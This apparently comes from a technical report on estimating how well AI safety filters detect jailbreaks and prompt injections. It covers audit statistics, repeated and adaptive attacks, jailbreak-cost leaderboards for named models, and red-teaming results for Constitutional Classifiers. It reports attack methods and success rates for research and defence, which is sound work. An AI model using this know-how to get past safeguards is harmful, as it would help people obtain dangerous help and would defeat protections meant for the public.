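Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, derive this limit for content moderation at large platforms and adjust it for confirmed reports that were not real misses. In the example, 42 confirmed misses would disprove a claim that the filter detects 95% of attacks. A lack of reports would not support the claim, since most victims may never notice or report an attack.

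Capture–recapture estimates the total number of attacks without an audit, using the overlap between two detection methods, but the estimate is too low when both methods tend to catch the same attacks. Suppose the first filter catches 790 of 1,000 attacks and a second catches 600. If their misses were independent, both would catch the same 474, and the estimated total would be 790 × 600 / 474, or 1,000. But obvious attacks tend to trigger both filters. If the overlap were 560, the estimate would be only 846, and the first filter would appear to detect 93% of attacks instead of 79%. Agarwal and colleagues reject capture–recapture as a way to combine audits with user appeals for a similar reason.

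### Auditing by filter score

An audit can find more missed attacks if it concentrates on requests that the filter almost flagged. To correct for this, the operator weights each attack found by 1/q, where q is the probability that the audit would select that request:

estimated misses = sum of 1/q over the missed attacks found

This is a form of importance weighting. It requires a known q above zero for every request that the filter passes, because the estimate leaves out any kind of request that the audit can never select. Gao and colleagues record these probabilities at Pinterest, where people review the items that the model escalates but only a sample of those it passes. They also warn that retraining on whatever labels are available can reinforce a model's blind spots.

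Suppose 20,000 of the passed requests scored just below the threshold and contain 150 missed attacks, while the other 974,215 scored as clearly harmless and contain 60, for a total of 210 missed attacks. The table compares three ways to audit 10,000 requests. The standard error is how far an estimate of that total typically falls from the true value.

| Audit | Near the threshold | Clearly harmless | Attacks found, on average | Standard error |
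|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 201 | 9,799 | 2.1 | 144 |
| Equal split | 5,000 | 5,000 | 37.8 | 110 |
| Liu's rule | 1,850 | 8,150 | 14.4 | 93 |

Yi Liu's rule samples each group at a rate proportional to the square root of the share of its requests that are violations. It finds fewer attacks than the equal split but gives a more precise estimate, because most of the uncertainty comes from the clearly harmless group. A random audit would need about 24,000 requests to match that precision.

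The equal split can also give false confidence. About three times in four, an audit using it would find no attacks in the clearly harmless group. It would then estimate about 150 misses, with a 95% interval of roughly 109 to 191, which excludes the true number. An audit can therefore find many attacks near the threshold and still underestimate how many the filter missed.

Operators have to estimate the share of attacks in each group from past audits. As with small trial runs, if those audits found no attacks in a low-scoring group, the rule might never sample that group again. Yi Liu recommends mixing in some ordinary sampling, usually between 10% and 50%. Dobi and colleagues add a small constant to every risk score so that each item has some chance of selection. With such a safeguard, a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

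### Combining human and automated labels

A language model can label far more requests than people can, but it makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses a small sample labelled by people to correct a large sample labelled by a model. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this formula for an average:

estimate = average of f over N items − average of (f − y) over n items

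Here f is the model's label and y is the human label, with 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless item. The first average uses the large sample, and the second measures the model's average error on the small one. The 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(variance of (f − y) / n + variance of f / N)

Suppose people label 300 of the 5,785 alarms and a model labels all of them. The model correctly labels 90% of the real attacks and wrongly labels 4% of the false alarms as attacks. Combining the two sets of labels reduces the margin of error for the filter's precision from 3.9 points with human labels alone to 2.7 points, as if people had labelled about 640 alarms.

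The two samples must be random draws from the same traffic, and the model must not have been trained on either. A large set of synthetic attacks can't replace the large sample, because the correction would be based on the model's errors on real requests but applied to an average over synthetic ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to samples that differ in a known way, or only in the share of each class, but synthetic attacks also differ from real ones in wording, usually by an unknown amount.

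The method is less helpful for missed attacks because they are rare. Suppose a model labels 500,000 passed requests, recognises 90% of the attacks and mislabels 0.1% of the harmless requests. People also label a random 10,000. The model's false alarms greatly outnumber the attacks, so the combined estimate has a margin of error more than twice as wide as the human labels alone would give.

*PPI++* (2023) addresses this problem by weighting the model's labels by λ, where λ = 1 gives the original method and λ = 0 ignores the model. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the same approach to evaluating AI systems and notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the model is biased. In this example, the best λ would narrow the margin by only about 7% compared with using human labels alone.

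The model would be better used here to choose which requests people review. It would flag about 595 of the 500,000 requests, and people who checked those would find about 95 of the 106 attacks. They would still need to audit a random sample of the unflagged requests, because the model may miss the same attacks as the filter.

### Finding the real mix of attacks

The 79% also depends on the assumed mix of real attacks. Estimating that mix from the filter's own alarms is circular, because a type of attack that the filter often misses will seem rarer than it is. In the example, 60% of the attacks are prompt injections, but the filter catches only 420 of those 600, so injections make up 53% of the 790 attacks it catches. Reweighting by the shares among caught attacks would raise the estimated detection rate from 79% to 80.6%.

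To correct the counts, testers need each check's detection rate on real attacks, which is what they are trying to find out. If they knew the rates, they could divide each count by its rate. For injections, 420 divided by 0.7 gives the true 600, and the same calculation works for the other three types.

In the earlier case, the filter catches only 300 of the 600 real injections (50%), and so 67% of all real attacks. Testers who divide 300 by the filter's detection rate on synthetic injections, 0.7, would estimate that there were 429 injections and conclude that the filter detects 81% of all attacks. A type of attack that the filter never catches would not appear in the corrected mix.

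The correction also requires someone to remove the false alarms first. Without reviewing any alarms, testers could instead estimate prevalence from the share of traffic that the filter flags, using the Rogan–Gladen formula:

prevalence = (share flagged − F) / (R − F)

With the correct rates, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.1% in the example. But if the false-positive rate in live traffic were 0.4% and the testers used 0.5%, the estimated prevalence would be negative. If the live rate were 0.6%, the estimate would be more than twice the true value. Dobi and colleagues use the formula to correct for labelling errors, and they measure the error rates on a sample drawn in the same way as the main one.

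A weighted audit avoids the circularity. For each type of attack, the operator adds the estimated misses to the confirmed alarms, then uses the total to calculate the type's share of attacks and its detection rate. Incident records are a weaker source because they leave out attacks that nobody noticed. User reports can also be misleading. Dobi and colleagues found that reports correlated only weakly with the measured prevalence of violations at Pinterest.

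Once testers have estimated the mix of real attacks, they can reweight the synthetic results to match it. This is a simple case of importance weighting, in which each synthetic attack is weighted by its type's share of real attacks divided by that type's share of test attacks. The reweighted detection rate still has the limits described earlier.

Dobi and colleagues use the effective sample size to measure how much precision is lost when weights are uneven. It equals the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the hypothetical test, each injection has a weight of 2.4, each harmful-content attack 0.8 and every other attack 0.4, so the 1,000 synthetic attacks have an effective sample size of about 595.

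## Do the results hold when attackers adapt and attacks change?

Every detection rate so far, including the reweighted ones, is an average over a fixed set of attacks. Such an average estimates how often the filter would stop someone who sends only one attack. A persistent attacker keeps trying until something gets through, so the filter's weakest point matters more than its average detection rate.

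### Repeated attempts

If each attack has a chance m of getting past the filter, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − m)^k

If a filter misses 1% of attacks, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. The hypothetical filter misses 14% of the test attacks, so an attacker would have a 53% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 95% chance in 20.

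A filter that misses none of 300 test attacks could still have a miss rate of up to about 1%, because the 3/n limit given earlier for false-positive rates, known as the rule of three, also applies to miss rates. To show that an attacker making 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once, testers would need about 5,800 attacks without a miss, and the result would apply only to attacks from the same source.

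Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are much harder to get past a filter than others. This makes repetition less effective than the formula suggests. Suppose half of all requests have a 2% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none. The average is still 1%, but 100 attempts would get only 43% of requests past the filter. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in repeated jailbreak attempts with 159 harmful prompts. The formula worked for each prompt separately, but the average success rate rose more slowly because a few prompts had extremely low chances of success.

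An attacker who sees what the filter blocks can improve the next attempt, so later attempts may succeed much more often than the average attack in the test. A fixed test can't measure this, because its attacks don't change in response to the filter.

Attackers can also gain a lot just by choosing well among existing attacks. Khan and P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, attacked Laya, a model that reads a text and picks one of several options, such as a category for a support ticket. They measured how often text added by an attacker made the model pick the attacker's option. The table compares the average over 34 added texts with the result for an attacker who could use the best of the 34 for each item:

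| Defence | Average text | Best of 34 | Formula's prediction for 34 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the text first | 18% | 84% | 99.9% |
| Training the model on other attacks | 5% | 58% | 83% |

The formula overestimated the attacker's success in both cases, but the average underestimated it by far more.

Repeating an unchanged attack can succeed because a language model's answers vary. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 responses to each request without changing it. A judge model found at least one success for 50% of the requests, while keyword matching found at least one for 100%. Judging errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly reports success for 1% of responses, it would report at least one success for 63% of requests whose 100 responses all failed. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving every attack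 method the same number of responses and reporting how failures accumulate over repeated attempts.

A large service also receives many more attempts than any test contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce harmful information, then extrapolated from the ten most dangerous queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Filter testers might extrapolate from the filter's scores in a similar way, since a narrowly blocked attack suggests that a similar one could get through. But the method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt.

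### Adaptive attacks on published defences

An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the defences' developers had reported rates near zero. Against two of the defences, the fixed attacks in a benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers also ran a contest with over 500 people, who succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks had all failed.

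Some of the twelve defences added instructions to the model's prompt or retrained the model instead of filtering, so the 90% is not an estimate for a typical filter. Nasr and colleagues also assumed that attackers had large computing budgets, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. An operator needs to know both, since a defence that takes weeks to break will still stop many attackers.

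### The cost of a reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, runs a leaderboard that measures this effort in dollars. For its first edition, in July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026) collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) put together another 500.

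They then ran the attacks on four companies' flagship models, with each developer's safeguards in place. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it obtained harmful help with at least 75% of the 72 requests in any of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

| System | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
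|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The expert had much more success than random search with the same building blocks. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 1.8% of the random ones. The random attacks include many combinations that an experienced attacker would never try.

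The $58 and $278 are the cost of the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who stops after finding one:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack

This attacker tests each attack on eight requests and continues only if at least half succeed. The estimate also gives less weight to near-copies, because a random search is less likely to find any of ten versions of one trick than any of ten different tricks. By this method, a universal jailbreak costs $102–206 for Grok 4.5 and $307–581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. Gemini's cost is therefore under $300 only by the simpler calculation, but the systems ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried. In biology, they found no universal jailbreak for any of the four.

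For systems that withstood every attack, the researchers used the rule of three to calculate a minimum cost. They counted three attacks as successful, which is about the most that is consistent with observing no successes. The minimum therefore depends partly on how much they tested, and twice as many failed attacks would roughly double it.

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because of their cost, so the leaderboard doesn't show how Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would do against them. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the results as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The automated judges also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks in a human-checked sample, so the true counts for the two weaker systems may be higher.

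The prices apply to whole systems rather than to their filters alone. When the researchers sent the chemical requests without a jailbreak, GPT-5.6 Sol's service rejected fewer than 3% of them before the model started to answer. But the system gave no harmful help with any of them, so something other than an input filter must have stopped the rest.

### Synthetic tests, red teams and live traffic

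Anthropic has published synthetic test results, human red-teaming results and live refusal rates for its Constitutional Classifiers. It trained these filters on synthetic examples that a model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. The first two rows of the table come from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, and the other four from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*:

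| Version | Synthetic jailbreaks blocked | Human red-teaming | Refusals in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prototype | not reported | about 4,720 hours, no universal jailbreak | about 44% |
| Improved version | over 95% | not targeted | 0.38 points more than without the filter |
| Last generation | not reported | 695,000 attempts, 13 serious finds | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for whole exchanges | not reported | 226,000 attempts, 2 serious finds | 0.038% |
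| Two-stage | not reported | 569,000 attempts, 5 serious finds | 0.036% |
| Final 2026 version | not reported | 198,000 attempts (1,736 hours), 1 serious find | 0.050% |

The 2025 results come from different versions of the filter. The prototype survived thousands of hours of red-teaming but refused far too much traffic to be usable. Red-teamers had not targeted the version with the low refusal rate, so the results don't show that a single filter blocked 95% of attacks, survived red-teaming and rarely refused harmless requests.

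A public challenge in February 2025 then produced a universal jailbreak within about a week. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chat interactions and that four teams won prizes. One team passed all eight levels with a single jailbreak. The organisers may not have used the same version of the system as in the earlier red-teaming, but the result shows that a high score on synthetic attacks is weak evidence about the best attack a large group can find.

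In the 2026 tests, a serious find is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The final version had the lowest rate of serious finds, with one in 198,000 attempts, but one find is too few for a firm comparison. At the previous generation's rate, the same number of attempts would have produced about 3.7. If the two versions were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the final version would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the payments and target questions between some rounds, which makes the rates harder to compare.

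The results also depend on who attacks the filter. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that nobody had yet found one for the final version, though that version had received less than half as many hours of red-teaming as the original prototype.

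Red-teamers can also find faults outside the filter. In Sharma and colleagues' bounty programme, an implementation error let some text reach the user after the filter had flagged an answer, and one participant exploited this in a report. Testing a filter on stored attacks would not reveal such an error.

### How test sets age

The third premise behind the hypothetical 86% was that the attacks on the filter would stay the same. Even if this is true when testing ends, it becomes less true over time.

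Public test sets become training data, which may be one reason Qwen3Guard-8B's score fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on Young's new ones. Developers also patch attacks that circulate widely, so Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them. A filter can therefore score higher on an old test without getting better at detecting new attacks.

New kinds of harm also appear. Sangfor, for example, had to update its production filter for six new threats. The protected systems change too, and results for one version of Grok would not have been a safe guide to results for the other. Experts found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the number for Grok 4.5 was similar or higher in each of the other four domains.

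Testers can try to imitate future attacks by holding some back while they build a defence. Khan and P did this with their text-cleaning defence. They recorded a digital fingerprint of the defence's code before they had any results on the held-out attacks, so they could show they hadn't changed it afterwards. The defence reduced the success of the attacks it was built for by 72%, but it reduced the success of held-out attacks written as sentences by only 27%.

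Even the 27% may be too optimistic. Khan and P acknowledge that they wrote all the attack families before running any tests, and that the people who built the defence knew the held-out families existed. The builders could have prepared for those attacks without meaning to, so attacks that nobody on the team had thought of might have been harder to stop.

Results can also fail to hold when harmless traffic changes. Khan and P set a detector's thresholds to give a 5% false-alarm rate, but the rate rose to 8–18% on a new set of options and on text in other languages.

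### Remedies and their costs

Keeping a test set private stops developers from training on it, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the labels or judging whether the attacks are realistic. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks and removed details of successful ones from its public report. A private test set also becomes less private with use, because a company that runs its own model can log every test item. FAR.AI gave developers the full report before publication so they could fix the weaknesses, which protects users but makes the same attacks less informative in later tests.

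Dated versions of a test show which attacks and systems a score refers to. FAR.AI gives its standard a version number, reports the weeks when it tested each model, and plans to update the attacks and results. But scores from different versions are comparable only if someone runs the older systems on the newer test, which may be impossible once a company has withdrawn a model.

Outsiders think of attacks that a filter's developers would not. Sharma and colleagues paid $95,000 in their bounty programme, or about $20 per estimated hour of red-teaming. Uninvited researchers cost less, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that they have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks, which companies can usually fix once they know about them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which finds and reports such flaws, so he has experience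 of the problem and a stake in it.

Red-teaming also has to continue as systems change. Anthropic announced a new programme for Claude Opus 4 in an update to *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), and invited reports of certain universal jailbreaks found on public forums. Repeated rounds are expensive, and their results depend on what the organisers reward. In Sharma and colleagues' programme, an answer earned payment once it contained half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, so participants had little reason to look for stronger attacks.

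### Safety cases

A developer deciding whether a system is safe enough to release can combine synthetic scores, red-team results and live refusal rates in a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), following a British defence standard, defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting.

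Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a hypothetical case for an AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such novices would need to ask.
2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered, and the developer records how many each person gets answered and how long it takes.
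3. The developer adds the time that other safeguards, such as account bans, would cost an attacker.
4. A mathematical model compares this effort with how long would-be attackers are willing to persist, then estimates how much harm the assistant would add.

As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 people would misuse an assistant without safeguards, but only 20 of them would spend more than 50 hours getting past the safeguards. If even skilled red-teamers need more than 50 hours, the safeguards should deter about 980 people. A detection rate of 86% can't replace the red-team hours in this calculation, because it doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes. It could support a narrower claim, such as that an update has not made one of the checks worse.

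The case can hold even if someone eventually finds a jailbreak. Red-teaming continues after release, and the developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk crosses a set threshold. Clymer and colleagues assume that these changes take up to a month. The developer therefore has to show that the risk would stay below the threshold for a month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

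Each claim in the argument needs its own evidence. One claim is that the safeguards in the test are no stronger than those in the released system. Anthropic's original prototype could not support this claim for a usable product, because it refused 44% of traffic and no company would release such a filter. Another claim is that the red-teamers are on average more capable than the novices and have comparable resources. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. FAR.AI's minimum of about $14,000 is below that limit, so it would not show that a universal jailbreak is out of a novice's reach.

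Some inputs to Clymer and colleagues' model are still guesses. They call the one-month response time arbitrary, and the model relies partly on expert surveys. If the experts underestimate how long attackers will persist, the estimated risk will be too low even if the red-team results are accurate. The example also covers only novices, so a developer would need a separate argument for skilled groups, who might find a jailbreak sooner than the red team did.
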